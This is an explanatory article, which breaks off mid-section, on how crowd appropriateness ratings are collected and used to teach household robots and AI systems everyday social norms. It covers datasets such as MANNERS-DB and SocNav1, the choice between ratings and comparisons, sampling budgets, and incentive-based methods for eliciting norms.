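# Crowd ratings of appropriateness on a 1-to-5 scale as normative data for AI systems

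## What appropriateness ratings are and why machines are trained on them

An appropriateness rating is a score a person gives for how fitting an action would be in a particular situation. Psychologists have collected such scores since the 1970s to study everyday manners. Robotics and AI researchers now collect them too, often on a scale from 1 (very inappropriate) to 5 (very appropriate), and use them to train machines or to check what machines have learned.

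A household robot in a living room where guests stand talking could vacuum, carry drinks or start a conversation. People who look at a picture of the room can score each action for appropriateness from 1 to 5. For *Mind Your Manners!*, Tjomsland, Kalkan and Gunes (2022) asked an online crowd to do this with simulated living rooms. One participant, looking at a robot in the middle of a group, explained the scores: "There is a person in the way. Only starting conversation is appropriate."

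The person who gives the scores is the rater. The situation is the scenario, which can be a picture, a line of text or a list of features such as the number of people and their distance from the robot. Each thing the robot could do is a candidate action, and raters score it separately from the others. Suppose five raters look at the living room and answer like this (the numbers are invented):

| Candidate action | Scores from five raters | Mean rating |
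|---|---|---|
| Vacuum | 1, 1, 2, 1, 1 | 1.2 |
| Carry drinks | 5, 5, 4, 1, 1 | 3.2 |
| Start a conversation | 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 3.0 |

The last column gives the mean rating. The rating distribution is the share of raters who gave each score. For the drinks, 40% gave a 5, 20% a 4 and 40% a 1. Drinks and conversation have nearly the same mean but very different distributions. Nobody objects much to the conversation, but two in five raters think the robot shouldn't be carrying drinks at all.

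### Why nobody just writes the rules down

Programmers could write rules instead of collecting crowd ratings, but the rules would need many exceptions. For example, a rule against vacuuming while people are talking fails when a guest drops a glass. An exception for broken glass would still not cover a guest who is asleep, or a host who asked for the floor to be done before dinner.

Most everyday norms have no agreed wording for a machine to copy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* (2020) gives the examples of how close to stand to someone in conversation and how loudly to talk. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024), in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, call these implicit norms: people cannot state them precisely as a single standard, but they agree on which cases follow the norm and which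 break it. The argument for ratings is more or less that people who cannot state a rule can still be asked to judge cases.

It isn't even clear that people have rules in their heads that someone could extract. Some psychologists think the mind stores norms as something like sentences. Others, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts, propose learned maps of what different environments reward, or the kind of mental model that guides a skilled craftsman. Another proposal is that some norms emerge from repeated interaction and aren't stored in any individual mind. If any of these alternatives is right, a written rulebook would be a reconstruction of the norms, with the errors that reconstruction brings.

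The other difficulty is that norms depend on the situation. *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues, 2025) uses American data in which reading, on a scale from 0 to 9, has a mean rating of 7.89 in class, 6.43 in church and 4.45 on a downtown sidewalk. No single rule about reading fits all three ratings. A separate rule for every pairing of the paper's 37 behaviours and 15 places would make 555 rules, and these would still leave out who is present and what happened earlier. Past events can matter a good deal in a home. In *LUDIUS* (2026), a test of household robots set in simulated weeks of family life, whether a resident's remark is a reason to bring an umbrella can depend on what the robot remembers from earlier.

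Large language models have weakened this case for ratings, though. Leibo and colleagues recall a puzzle that Amodei and colleagues posed in 2016, in which a cleaning robot should throw away a stray candy wrapper but put aside a stray phone. Researchers then assumed that a designer would have to write a reward function, a formula that scores the robot's results. A formula that only rewarded a clean room would be easy to write, but making it "subject to common sense constraints" looked very hard. A language model has already learned that wrappers rarely belong to anyone, and its user can tell it to behave as a human janitor would.

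Language models do seem to know everyday norms. Strimling and colleagues found that GPT-4.5, a model from early 2025, estimated the average American rating more accurately than any of the 555 people whose ratings made up that average. They needed those people's ratings to find this out. And a model that knows a norm may still fail to act on it. *NormAct* (2026) put AI planners into simulated scenes governed by unspoken norms and found low compliance when the planners received no cue about the norm. The scenes were synthetic and the tasks short, so the result is weak evidence of how any particular robot would behave in a real kitchen. It does suggest that a machine's general knowledge of manners doesn't replace checking its choices against human judgement, case by case.

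### What people do, approve of, and think others approve of

"Norm" can mean several things, which may differ from one another. One is what people do. For example, perhaps most households let the robot vacuum run during a dinner party. Another is what a person approves of, which philosophers call a personal normative belief. A third is what that person thinks others approve of, called a normative expectation. A guest may not mind the vacuuming and still be sure that everyone else finds it rude.

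People's own views can differ widely from what they think others believe. The entry on *Social Norms* (2011) in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a 1972 study in which every landlord interviewed was willing to rent to an unmarried couple, but estimated that only half of other landlords would. Polling the landlords about their own views would have suggested that the old norm had disappeared, even though they believed half of their colleagues still followed it. According to the same entry, often only the belief about others affects behaviour.

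Appropriateness ratings concern how people should behave, which psychologists call the injunctive side of norms, rather than what people do. Whether raters report their own view or what they believe others consider appropriate (the perceived norm) depends a great deal on how the researcher asks.

### From student diaries to robots

The method goes back to Price and Bouffard's *Behavioral appropriateness and situational constraint as dimensions of social behavior* (1974). To get a list of ordinary behaviours, they had a group of students keep a detailed diary for a day, then drew 15 behaviours from the diaries, including talking, eating, kissing, belching, mumbling and fighting. They paired these with 15 situations, such as a class, a church, a job interview, a bar, an elevator and one's own room. Then 52 undergraduates rated the appropriateness of each of the 225 combinations on a scale from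 0 to 9.

The answers form a grid of behaviours and situations that can be averaged in two ways. A behaviour's average across all the situations shows how acceptable it is in general, which Price and Bouffard called behavioural appropriateness. Eating scored well above shouting. A situation's average across all the behaviours shows how much is acceptable there, and a low average means high situational constraint. For example, most of the listed behaviours are inappropriate in a church, but very few are in one's own room. A second study, with 42 new participants and different measurement methods, gave the two concepts some initial support.

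A machine could not work out every rating from the average for the behaviour and the average for the place alone, because Price and Bouffard found that the particular pairing of behaviour and situation also accounted for a substantial part of the variation. Reading, for example, scores far lower on a sidewalk than in a classroom, though hardly anyone would call the sidewalk the stricter place. In a companion study from the same year, *The Taxonomic Classification of Behaviors and Situations*, Price sorted the situations into four clusters and the behaviours into four more, and found that some clusters of behaviour were appropriate only in certain clusters of situation.

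*Appropriateness ratings of everyday behaviors in the United States* (2023) repeated the original study with 555 Americans, 37 behaviours and the same list of situations. It then averaged the ratings across situations to examine why some behaviours are more acceptable overall. This is reasonable for a question about shouting in general, but a robot always acts in a particular situation and has to choose an action that fits it. That limits how far one can borrow from the psychologists' analysis.

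Other psychologists have used the grid in more countries. Eriksson, Strimling and colleagues surveyed 25,422 people in 90 societies about 15 behaviours in 10 situations, on a scale from 1 to 6 (*Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures*, 2025). They took the situations from a cross-national survey of twenty years earlier. Roboticists replaced the list of human behaviours with a list of things a robot can do. *GRACE* (2024) used 1-to-5 scores and the raters' written explanations to generate robot actions, and *Mind the Context* (2026) extends the same scale from homes to offices.

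### Why a score and not a choice between two actions

Researchers can also show people two candidate actions and ask which is better. This pairwise comparison establishes only that one is better than the other. With a 1-to-5 rating, a person can also say that both are bad.

The limitation is easiest to see in the standard mathematical model of comparisons, named after Bradley and Terry. It gives each action a hidden score s, and sets the probability that someone prefers action a to action b at

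1 / (1 + e^−(s_a − s_b)).

The formula uses only the difference between scores, so subtracting ten from every score changes none of the predicted choices. Researchers therefore cannot learn whether the winner among the three living-room actions is welcome or just the least rude, however many comparisons they collect. In *The Benefits of Diversity*, Fageot, Grossglauser and colleagues (2026) get this information by treating a rating as a comparison with an imaginary neutral item. Their model learns from the data the level that separates what people judge favourably from what they judge unfavourably. Adding "do nothing" to the list of actions would partly solve the problem by showing which actions are worse than standing still, but standing still can itself be rude if a guest has just asked for help.

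Ratings are quick to give, but people use the scale inconsistently, and many good items can get the top score, which leaves no way to rank them. *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators* (2026) points out that even a thumbs-up, the simplest rating, can mean different things to different evaluators. Most of the published work that Fageot and colleagues review favours comparisons over ratings, but they find that, for a fixed budget, a mixture can work better than either alone when the order of the top few items matters most and the comparisons concentrate on those items. *InterSocialBench* (2026) collects both kinds of judgement about companion robots, asking for a preferred action and for explicit positive and negative verdicts on the same candidates.

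For a robot among guests, recognizing when every action is unwelcome probably matters more than ranking the top few correctly, because picking the second-best action does little harm and going ahead when none is welcome could do much more.

### From the question to the action

Using crowd ratings to guide a robot requires several decisions, including how to word the question and which scale to use. The wording determines whose approval the raters report. Five labelled points form an ordinal scale, where 4 is better than 3 but the step from 3 to 4 may not be as large as the step from 1 to 2. Averaging the ratings treats the points as an interval scale, where equal numerical steps represent equal differences.

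Ratings reflect raters' habits as well as their opinions. Some raters are lenient and others avoid the ends of the scale, habits that psychologists call response styles. To measure how far raters agree, researchers often compute an intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of the variation in ratings that comes from differences between scenarios rather than between raters. An ICC of 1 means that all raters give a scenario the same score, while an ICC near 0 means that knowing the scenario barely helps predict the next rater's score.

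An aggregation rule combines the raters' scores into one number. *StARS* (Ozbey, Doğan and colleagues, 2026) describes the traditional approach, in which researchers average the scores for an action in a scenario and train a model to predict that average from the scenario's features. The robot then selects the action with the highest predicted score. Researchers commonly report the model's accuracy as a root-mean-square error (RMSE), the square root of the average squared gap between predicted and target scores. An RMSE of 0.5 means a typical miss of about half a point.

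In the invented living room above, a model that predicted the average ratings perfectly, with an RMSE of zero, would have the robot serve drinks, which averaged 3.2, rather than start a conversation, which averaged 3.0. But two of the five raters gave serving drinks the lowest score on the scale. Ozbey and colleagues object to the traditional approach because of this kind of disagreement. At a crowded gathering, one person may expect a robot to serve drinks while others find it distracting or risky. Under a different aggregation rule, which picks the action whose lowest score is highest, the robot would start a conversation.

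## How scenarios, actions and ratings are collected

The living-room scores in the previous section were made up. To collect real scores, researchers first create fictional living rooms, because they can't send a crowd of raters into a thousand homes. Tjomsland and colleagues did this for MANNERS-DB, a dataset they published in 2022 that several later projects have built on.

### A thousand living rooms

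The scenarios all take place in one living room built in Unity, a program for making video games. A script added a robot, human figures, children, pets and sometimes music. Using a simulator made it possible to vary all of these at once, which would be very hard in a real room.

The script produced 1,000 still scenes. Raters saw each scene as a picture, while the machine-learning models received it as a list of 29 numbers. Some of these numbers count the people (up to nine), children (up to two) and animals (at most one). Others record the distance and direction from the robot to the three nearest people, and who is facing whom. The rest include the size of any group standing together, the people on the sofa and the area in which the robot would work.

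The script sampled values uniformly, so every value in a feature's range was equally likely. The number of people ranges from zero to nine, so about 10% of the scenes should have an empty room, and about 10% do. Music plays in only about 10% of the scenes, although an even draw between on and off would put it in half. Some features don't apply to every scene. A room with one person has no second-nearest person, for example, so the dataset gives that missing person a distance of 50 and a direction of 1,000, values that nobody in the room could have.

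Each picture came with eight actions. Seven were always the same: vacuuming, mopping, and carrying warm food, cold food, drinks, small objects or big objects. In some scenes a circle around the robot marked the area where it would work, and the eighth action was picking things up. In others an arrow showed the direction it would act in, and the eighth action was starting a conversation. Tjomsland and colleagues count vacuuming inside a circle and vacuuming along an arrow as two actions, for a total of 16. Neither list included doing nothing, so a rater who wanted the robot to stand still could only express that by giving every action a low score.

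The raters were English speakers on a crowdsourcing platform, and 15 were meant to score each scene. Tjomsland and colleagues then trained and tested their models on 750 of the scenes. *GRACE* describes MANNERS-DB as 750 scenes with 11,050 annotations. Each annotation is one rater's full set of answers about one scene, so there are nearly 15 per scene on average, and together they contain about 88,000 appropriateness ratings.

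The page also included a question about whether the scene contained an animal or a child, to screen out people who clicked without looking. This check is fairly weak, because someone who guesses will often be right, and someone who has looked at the picture may still score the actions carelessly. The question could also affect the scores, because raters who have to look for children and animals may give them more weight. Testing this would require a second group of raters who never saw the question.

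Another way to clean the data is to drop the raters who disagree most with the others. Tjomsland and colleagues mention earlier work that cut 15 judgements to 10 this way, but they saw no need to do so. It would be risky with appropriateness ratings, because a rater who disagrees may be careless or may sincerely not want a robot carrying drinks past them.

Raters also had to explain their scores in their own words. One wrote that a robot alone in the room "can complete jobs but not provide services to others." Another scene showed the robot heading away from a group, and a rater supposed that it "could be bringing food or drinks left from them." A still picture doesn't show where the robot has been, so this rater imagined what had happened and scored the action on that basis. Two people who give the same action a 2 and a 5 may have imagined different errands, and might agree on what is appropriate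 if they had watched the same video of the scene.

For *GRACE*, one researcher read 100 such explanations from MannersDB+, a larger successor dataset, and found nine recurring themes, including safety, crowding and whether people looked busy. Noise is an obvious objection to vacuuming, but the raters saw pictures without sound, and they mentioned noise too rarely for the team to use it.

### What the scores showed

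Intrusive tasks such as vacuuming, mopping and carrying big objects scored low when the robot was close to someone and higher as it moved away. Carrying drinks or small objects scored better overall, and its scores depended less on distance. The number of people in the room had close to zero correlation with the scores for most actions. Only vacuuming and mopping scored noticeably lower in fuller rooms.

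Ratings also depended on which way the robot and the nearest person were facing. Conversation scored highest when they faced each other. All other actions scored highest when neither faced the other, although this made little difference for serving food and drinks.

Tjomsland and colleagues found that the appropriateness score for a robot starting a conversation was highest in the person's intimate zone and fell steadily with distance. The zones come from the anthropologist Edward Hall, who divided the space around a person into an intimate zone for embraces, a personal zone for friends, a social zone for acquaintances and a public zone for strangers. The researchers had expected the score to start low at very short range, peak in the personal zone and then decline, because in earlier studies people who were introduced to a robot preferred it to stay in the social zone and let it come closer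 only after the first interactions.

This is weak evidence that people want robots to come that close. The raters saw a picture rather than having a robot near them, and they had to take its position as given. Once a robot is 30 centimetres from someone's face, saying hello may well be the best thing left for it to do. The rater quoted earlier, who found only conversation appropriate, seems to have reasoned this way. The scores measure how appropriate it is for the robot to speak from there, not whether it should have come so close.

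### A grid of phrases and a floor plan

Strimling and colleagues used a survey of 555 Americans that kept all 555 pairings of a behaviour and a situation, including doing a jigsaw puzzle at a job interview and bringing a dog to the movies. It had no random scenes. Each scenario is a short phrase, and the 0-to-9 scale is labelled only at its ends, "extremely inappropriate" and "extremely appropriate".

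Raters have to imagine even more of the situation from a phrase than from a picture. For example, waving to a friend in one's own room got a mean rating of 7.72, but the raters may have pictured the friend in the doorway, across the street or on a screen.

The researchers recruited participants in January 2023 through Prolific, a website that finds people for studies, and aimed for a balance of gender, age, politics and education. Each participant rated 50 of the 555 scenarios, made up of 10 behaviours in each of 5 situations. Strimling and colleagues report about 40 ratings per scenario, although 555 participants giving 50 ratings each would average 50 per scenario. The median standard error was 0.32, so a typical scenario's mean would shift by about a third of a point with a new set of raters.

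In *SocNav1*, Manso, Núñez and colleagues (2020) asked more narrowly how much a robot disturbs people by being where it is. Raters saw a floor plan eight metres square, with the robot in the centre, people and objects placed at random around it, and parallel lines joining anyone who was interacting. They were not given a list of actions. They rated each scene on a slider from 0 (unacceptable) to 100 (perfect), with four labels in between that faded into one another, or pressed a button to skip it.

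Only 12 people rated the scenarios, all living in Spain. Three were researchers on the project and the others were computer science students. They gave 9,280 scores to 5,735 scenarios, or about 1.6 per scenario, and nearly half of the scenarios have a score from only one person. Three of the 12 supplied about 60% of the scores, so their habits and tastes affect the whole dataset.

The raters also had guidelines, which said that a collision with a person should score 0, that driving between two people who are talking should score at most 20, and that closer distances were more acceptable in a crowded room. Manso and colleagues told raters to feel free to express how they would feel, but a model trained on these scores will learn the cap of 20 partly because the researchers wrote it down. The researchers therefore still wrote some of the rules, although the attraction of ratings was that nobody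 would have to.

Manso and colleagues acknowledge that the scores record how people think they would feel, "not how they would feel if they were actually there." They had good reason to use simulation, because they wanted the widest possible range of situations and researchers can't run a robot into real people to measure their discomfort.

MannersDB+, the successor to MANNERS-DB, has 3,000 living-room scenes, with 1,000 each for the small humanoid robot NAO, the child-sized Pepper and the PR2, a bulky research robot with two arms. Raters scored nine actions from 1 to 5: the seven that MANNERS-DB used throughout, plus both picking things up and starting a conversation.

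Ozbey and colleagues report that MannersDB+ has 9,238 annotations from 444 annotators, an average of 3.08 per scene and about 21 per person. *GRACE* instead reports 9,238 human annotators. Ozbey and colleagues' version must be right, because 9,238 annotations divided by 3,000 scenes is 3.08. Treating 9,238 as the number of annotators would overstate how many people's views the dataset reflects by a factor of about twenty.

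| Dataset | What the rater sees | Scale | Scenarios | Raters per scenario |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MANNERS-DB | Picture of a living room, 8 actions | 1 to 5 | 750 | about 15 |
| MannersDB+ | Picture of a living room, 9 actions | 1 to 5 | 3,000 | about 3 |
| US survey | Phrase naming a behaviour and a place | 0 to 9 | 555 | about 40 |
| SocNav1 | Floor plan with a robot in the centre | 0 to 100 | 5,735 | about 1.6 |

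### More scenes or more raters

MANNERS-DB and MannersDB+ contain similar numbers of ratings. Multiplying annotations by actions gives about 88,000 for MANNERS-DB and 83,000 for MannersDB+. MANNERS-DB has 15 opinions about each of 750 scenes, and MannersDB+ has 3 about each of 3,000.

Suppose a team can pay for 9,000 annotations and must choose between 600 scenes with 15 raters each and 3,000 scenes with 3 raters each. Suppose also that the scores for vacuuming in any one scene have a standard deviation of 1.2, so a typical rating is a little over a point from the population mean. The standard error of the mean rating from n raters is then 1.2 / √n, which is 0.31 with 15 raters and 0.69 with 3. Using 15 raters per scene is therefore better for learning about one particular scene.

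A model learns from many scenes at once, though, and this changes the answer. Say that in one scene out of 30 the robot is between a child and a dog, and that the true means of these scenes have a standard deviation of 0.6, because they differ in other ways too. To find out how people feel about vacuuming between a child and a dog in general, the team averages over all m such scenes. The standard error is

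√(0.6² / m + 1.2² / (m × n)).

The plan with 600 scenes and 15 raters per scene has 20 scenes of this kind, and the plan with 3,000 scenes and 3 raters per scene has 100. Both have 300 annotations of these scenes, so the part of the formula that reflects differences between raters is the same. The part that reflects differences between scenes is one fifth as large with 100 scenes. The total is 0.15 for the first plan and 0.09 for the second. For learning general patterns, more scenes are therefore better than more raters per scene, at least as long as making another scene costs almost nothing.

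Several studies of other kinds of labelling also favour labelling more items over collecting more labels per item. *Learning From Noisy Singly-labeled Data* (2017) found it better to label many examples once than a few examples several times, provided that examples are cheap and the workers are good enough. *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (2026) studied conversations that several people had labelled for emotion. The first extra label on an item improved predictions about the panel roughly three times as much as the second, and spreading a budget across items beat concentrating it at all 15 budget levels in the simulation. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) found that, for ranking competing systems, rating n documents once gave more stable results than rating half as many twice.

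The advice can reverse when the ratings are used to test models. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) simulated comparisons of two models against human judgements. Extra raters helped more than extra items when the metric was each model's average distance from the human ratings, and even with 1,000 items, a reliable comparison required at least 25 raters per item. Extra items helped more when the metric was how often each model came closer to the human ratings. A team could reasonably collect 3 ratings per scene for training and many more per scene for testing.

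The formula above also makes both plans look better than they are, because it treats every score as coming from a new person. In MannersDB+ each rater scored about 21 scenes, and a lenient rater is probably lenient in all of them. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) took such habits into account and found that tests then need a bigger budget and more raters per item. In one dataset of toxic language, the best number of raters rose from 9 to 20 once the analysis allowed for separate groups of raters working on separate batches. SocNav1 is the most affected, since more scores from the same 12 people would not cancel out those people's habits.

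Small panels also tend to miss minority opinions. In the previous section's invented living room, two in five raters gave serving drinks the lowest score. If 40% of the whole population felt that way, a panel of three would include none of them about 22% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6), and the data would then show no strong objection. With 15 raters, this would happen in about one scene in 2,000. But if only one person in ten objected, even a panel of 15 would miss them all about a fifth of the time. For studying disagreement about particular scenes, the 750 scenes in MANNERS-DB are therefore much more useful than the 3,000 in its successor.

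### Rare scenes and common ones

There are too many possible scenes to rate them all, and a thousand scenes are a very small sample of them. The whole-number features in MANNERS-DB for people, children, animals, sofa and music, plus the choice between circle and arrow, alone give 10 × 3 × 2 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 720 combinations. A few of these are impossible, since an empty room can't have two people on the sofa. Sorting the distance to the nearest person into Hall's four zones and the direction into four quarters multiplies the total by 16, to 11,520. Doing the same for each of the three nearest people gives almost 3 million, without counting who is facing whom.

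The American survey could cover every combination only because its scenarios have just two features. Adding ten yes-or-no details, such as whether it is late at night or whether a child is present, would increase the number of scenarios from 555 to 568,320.

So researchers have to sample, and their choice of scenes affects any average over them. Suppose that vacuuming scores 4.5 in an empty living room and 2.0 in an occupied one (again invented figures). If 10% of the scenes are empty, as in MANNERS-DB, the overall mean is 2.25, and vacuuming looks like something a robot should hardly ever do. In a home where the living room is empty 60% of the time, the same ratings would give a mean of 3.5.

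Political scientists have had the same problem with surveys that ask people to choose between two imaginary candidates with randomly assigned attributes. De la Cuesta, Egami and Imai (2022), in *Improving the External Validity of Conjoint Analysis*, reviewed articles using this method and found that 88% drew every attribute uniformly, which gives unrealistic candidates the same weight as realistic ones. They then reanalysed an experiment in which a candidate's gender had made almost no difference in elections to Congress. When they weighted the imaginary candidates to resemble actual members of Congress, Republican women had a disadvantage and Democratic women had an advantage. The weighting changed little for presidential candidates, because the effect of gender hardly depended on their other attributes.

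Ratings of robots are probably closer to the Congress case. The effect of distance depends on the action, and probably also on whether the nearest person is asleep or holding a tray. A finding such as "people mind vacuuming more than mopping" therefore depends partly on which scenes the script happened to draw. A model's average error also depends on the scenes drawn. In a uniformly sampled test set, an error at a nine-person party counts as much as an error in an empty room.

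It probably makes sense to sample scenes evenly when collecting ratings and to apply realistic weights later, when reporting averages and errors. A dataset that copied ordinary life would consist mostly of rooms with nobody or one person in them. A model trained on it would have very few examples of crowded rooms with a toddler near the robot's wheels, where a mistake could do real harm.

The weights depend on how often each combination of features occurs, such as six adults, a dog and music in a living room, and these frequencies are hard to look up. When they are unavailable, De la Cuesta and colleagues suggest using only how common each feature is by itself, which assumes that features interact in pairs at most. For a home robot, the full frequencies may not be hard to get, because a log of who was in the room over a few ordinary weeks would provide most of them without any raters.

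## What question the raters are answering

A rater can read "How appropriate is this?" in at least three ways. Suppose Maria is rating a robot that is vacuuming among seated guests. The wording lets her honestly give any of three answers. Her own view is a 4, but she thinks the social norm would make it a 2. She would predict 3 as the most common answer, because she suspects that people who take surveys for money click the middle when they are unsure.

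Maria's choice of reading often makes no difference because the readings lead to the same answer, but it would have mattered a good deal for the landlords in the 1972 study.

The question's wording matters too. In *Experimental methods*, Charness, Dimant and colleagues (2025) review how economists measure norms and note that researchers have asked what is "fair", what people "should do" and what is "appropriate". Someone asked what is "fair" may think of rewards in proportion to effort, even if they know that a norm of equal shares could also apply.

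### Paying raters to match each other

Economists tend to distrust unpaid answers because respondents lose nothing by giving a careless or flattering one. But researchers can't pay for correct answers about norms, because nobody has an answer key. *Identifying Social Norms Using Coordination Games* (Krupka and Weber, 2013) proposed paying raters for agreeing with one another.

The raters read about a person who must choose between several actions. They score every action on a four-point scale: very socially inappropriate, somewhat socially inappropriate, somewhat socially appropriate or very socially appropriate. At the end, the experimenter draws one action at random and pays a bonus to everyone who gave it the most common rating in that session.

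The raters can't talk to each other, so they need a focal point, an answer that stands out enough that each rater expects the others to choose it. Krupka and Weber assume that the shared norm is that answer. They left out a neutral option because raters could have matched each other by choosing it without thinking about the norm. A 1-to-5 scale has a neutral midpoint, but Charness and colleagues cite a later test in which raters seemed to choose the neutral option because they felt neutral rather than to match other raters.

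Krupka and Weber tried the method on 199 people in Pittsburgh and Michigan, using the dictator game, in which one person divides $10 with a stranger who has no say. The table below shows how 107 of them rated giving the stranger $2 and keeping $8. In Pittsburgh, participants got $7 for turning up and a $5 bonus for a match. The last column shows what each answer would have paid there if this action had been drawn and the session had answered like the whole group.

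| Rating of "give $2" | Share of raters | Numerical score | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very inappropriate | 35% | −1 | $7 |
| Somewhat inappropriate | 51% | −1/3 | $12 |
| Somewhat appropriate | 10% | 1/3 | $7 |
| Very appropriate | 4% | 1 | $7 |

A rater who thinks $2 is a decent gift, but expects most people to call it somewhat inappropriate, loses $5 by giving their own opinion. The action's norm score of −0.44 is the mean of the numerical scores, and taking the mean treats the four points as evenly spaced.

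The other 92 raters read a version in which both people start with $5 and the decision-maker may give or take. Keeping $6 and leaving $4 now means taking $1, where before it meant giving $4. The final split is the same, but the mean rating fell from 0.14 to −0.09. Norms apply to actions as well as outcomes, so two robot datasets may get different scores for the same movement if one describes it as "carry the plate away" and the other as "tidy up".

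To connect the scores to behaviour, Krupka and Weber assume that a person values an action a at

u(a) = V(π(a)) + γN(a),

where π(a) is the money the person gets from the action, V is what that money is worth to them, N(a) is the norm score and γ is how much they care about the norm. They fitted this to the choices of people who had not done any rating. These people were willing to give up roughly $5 to do something socially appropriate instead of something socially inappropriate. That is decent evidence that the scores measure something people act on.

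Paying raters a bonus for guessing the most common answer can hide objections that matter for training a robot. Suppose 60% of people would rate a robot carrying drinks a 4 and the other 40% would rate it a 1 (invented figures). Their own views average 2.8. If they all correctly guess that 4 is the most common answer and want the bonus, they all answer 4, so the mean is 4.0 and the objections don't appear in the data. Any remaining spread shows uncertainty about the norm rather than dislike of the action.

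### What the tests of the method found

The money itself seems to make little difference. Charness and colleagues review several tests, including a 2015 experiment in which 270 university students rated offers in the ultimatum game, where the other player can refuse the split and leave both with nothing. All the students guessed which rating would be most common, but only about half could earn a bonus for being right. On a scale from 1 to 4, offering nothing got a mean rating of 1.09 in both groups, and payment had a negligible effect across all offers. The review also covers a 2025 working paper on drug prices, a lost wallet and a beggar, in which payment modestly improved the quality of answers and reduced bias when people had a selfish reason to answer wrongly.

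A more worrying problem is that the original instructions ask whether "you believe" an action is appropriate, but raters earn a bonus for matching everyone else. König-Kersting (2024), in *On the robustness of social norm elicitation*, tested whether this mismatch matters with 1,228 American crowd workers and six versions of the task. One version kept the original wording. Of the three others that paid a bonus, one repeated the reminder about it on every screen, one dropped the reminder after the instructions, and one removed the conflict by asking what most people think. The last two paid no bonus and asked for either the participant's own belief or a guess about most participants' answers.

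The ratings barely changed when people were asked directly about most people's views. In the first of two rounds, those people rated gifts of $0 to $3 differently, but this difference didn't appear in the second round or among participants who had understood the payment.

In that first round, only 52% could say afterwards whether the task had asked for their own belief or most people's, and only 44% could say how the payment worked. In the second round, asking participants questions about the instructions beforehand raised both figures to 69% but didn't change the ratings much. König-Kersting suggests this is because people's own views and the norm largely coincide in the dictator game, so someone who answers the wrong question still gives the right number. I think this explanation is better to plan around than the alternative, that the method works even on confused people. He cites research,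 including a study at a financial-services firm, in which personal beliefs did not track the norm well.

Raters might still match each other on something other than the norm. In *The Coordinating Power of Social Norms*, Fallucchi and Nosenzo (2020) tested this by giving raters another way to match, a row of four faces ranging from a frown to a broad smile. In a pilot where people earned money only for picking the same face as everyone else, 88% picked the broad smile when it was slightly larger than the rest. In the main experiment, each of the four ratings had one of the faces attached, and 773 people rated behavior in the dictator game.

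For gifts of up to half the money, where most people agree about the norm, the faces made no detectable difference. Without faces, raters were split on giving away all $10, with 34% choosing "very inappropriate" and 37% "very appropriate". Adding the faces raised the "very appropriate" share to 52% with the enlarged smile and 53% with faces of equal size. The enlargement therefore can't explain the shift, and a smile next to the top rating may have made raters more likely to choose it. A second study by the same researchers didn't reproduce the distortion, as Charness and colleagues report.

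The instructions, printed in the *Online Supplemental Material for the Paper "The Coordinating Power of Social Norms"*, combine all three of Maria's readings. They define appropriate behaviour as what most people would agree is correct, call for truthful answers "based on your opinions", and offer payment for matching the most common answer. In the dictator game, raters can probably satisfy all three with the same answer. Household robots are so new that many of their actions may have no settled norm, and paid matching is least trustworthy in those cases.

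Huffman, Kohno and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring social norm variation across contexts*, compared the method with asking people directly. Of 751 Americans, one group, the evaluators, rated the actions without a bonus, others guessed the evaluators' most common rating, and the rest did the Krupka-Weber task. Every group rated taking money as worse than giving less of it. On the scale from −1 to 1, the gap was about 0.43 for the evaluators, 0.36 for people paid to guess the evaluators' ratings and 0.22 for the paid Krupka-Weber raters. Only the difference between the evaluators and the Krupka-Weber raters was clearly larger than chance.

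Roughly half of the Krupka-Weber raters got a question about the task wrong at the first attempt, compared with fewer than one in ten evaluators. Confusion may have shrunk the gap between their ratings of the two games. Huffman and colleagues also suggest that people trying to match each other fall back on the final payouts, which are identical in both games. If people rating robots did the same, they might focus on something obvious, such as the number of people in the room, and pay less attention to the guest who has fallen asleep.

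The evaluators' scores also predicted real choices best, but only by a slim margin and on data from 106 students. The instructions defined "socially appropriate" by what most people agree on, so the evaluators weren't giving purely personal views. The experiment is therefore a poor guide to cases where someone's own view differs from the norm.

Charness and colleagues describe a two-step method from 2009 that looks more useful for those cases. Participants first say what they themselves think someone should do, without a bonus, and then earn money for guessing how many others gave the same answer. In the living room example, this would show whether people object to the vacuum themselves or only expect others to. The method requires twice as many answers, and people may still answer the first question in a way that makes them look good.

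### Asking about facts instead

A developer could try to avoid the ambiguity by asking raters only about facts, such as whether the robot is noisy or blocking someone's way, and then applying a written rule to their answers. In *Judging facts, judging norms*, Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) found that this method gives different verdicts from asking people for a judgement directly.

The researchers invented four codes: a dress code, a school meal policy, a pet code for an apartment building and rules for comments on a forum. Each code prohibited three features, such as high sugar content in a meal. For each code, they collected 2,000 images or snippets of text. Twenty people per item said whether each feature was present, without seeing the code. If a person marked at least one feature as present, the researchers recorded that person's answer as a violation. Another 20 people per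 item saw the code and said whether the item broke it.

Logically the two procedures should agree, but people who judged facts produced more violations than people who judged the rule. The average difference was under 8 percentage points for clothing and comments and between 15 and 20 points for meals and pets. Ignoring direction, the labels differed by about 10 points for clothing and comments and 20 for meals and pets. At the average difference, a meal that violated the rule according to 60% of the people who judged facts would be a violation for only 40 to 45% of the people who judged the rule.

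The gap remained when the researchers told a further group what the facts were for, for example that the clothes were for an office or school, so missing context doesn't explain it. Asking for the reasons before the verdict made no significant difference. Balagopalan and colleagues think people give the benefit of the doubt when a mistake could harm someone, which isn't a concern when they are only judging whether a meal is high in sugar.

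Models trained on the factual labels were also too harsh, wrongly reporting more violations. This reduced accuracy about as much as corrupting 20 to 40% of the training labels or discarding 50 to 95% of the data. For the forum comments, switching to direct judgements improved accuracy by 5.5%, while using a larger model trained on the factual labels improved it by only 2.1%. The test favoured models trained on direct judgements because it scored all models against direct judgements. That is fair if the aim is to predict what people would decide, as it usually is with appropriateness ratings.

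A robot trained on answers to "is it in the way?" might therefore hold back more often than people want. For robots, the gap could be a different size or even run in the opposite direction, because raters who are lenient about a tenant's dog may not be as lenient about a machine.

### What one score leaves out

Even a rater who understands the question perfectly gives only one number per action, and very different judgements can produce the same number.

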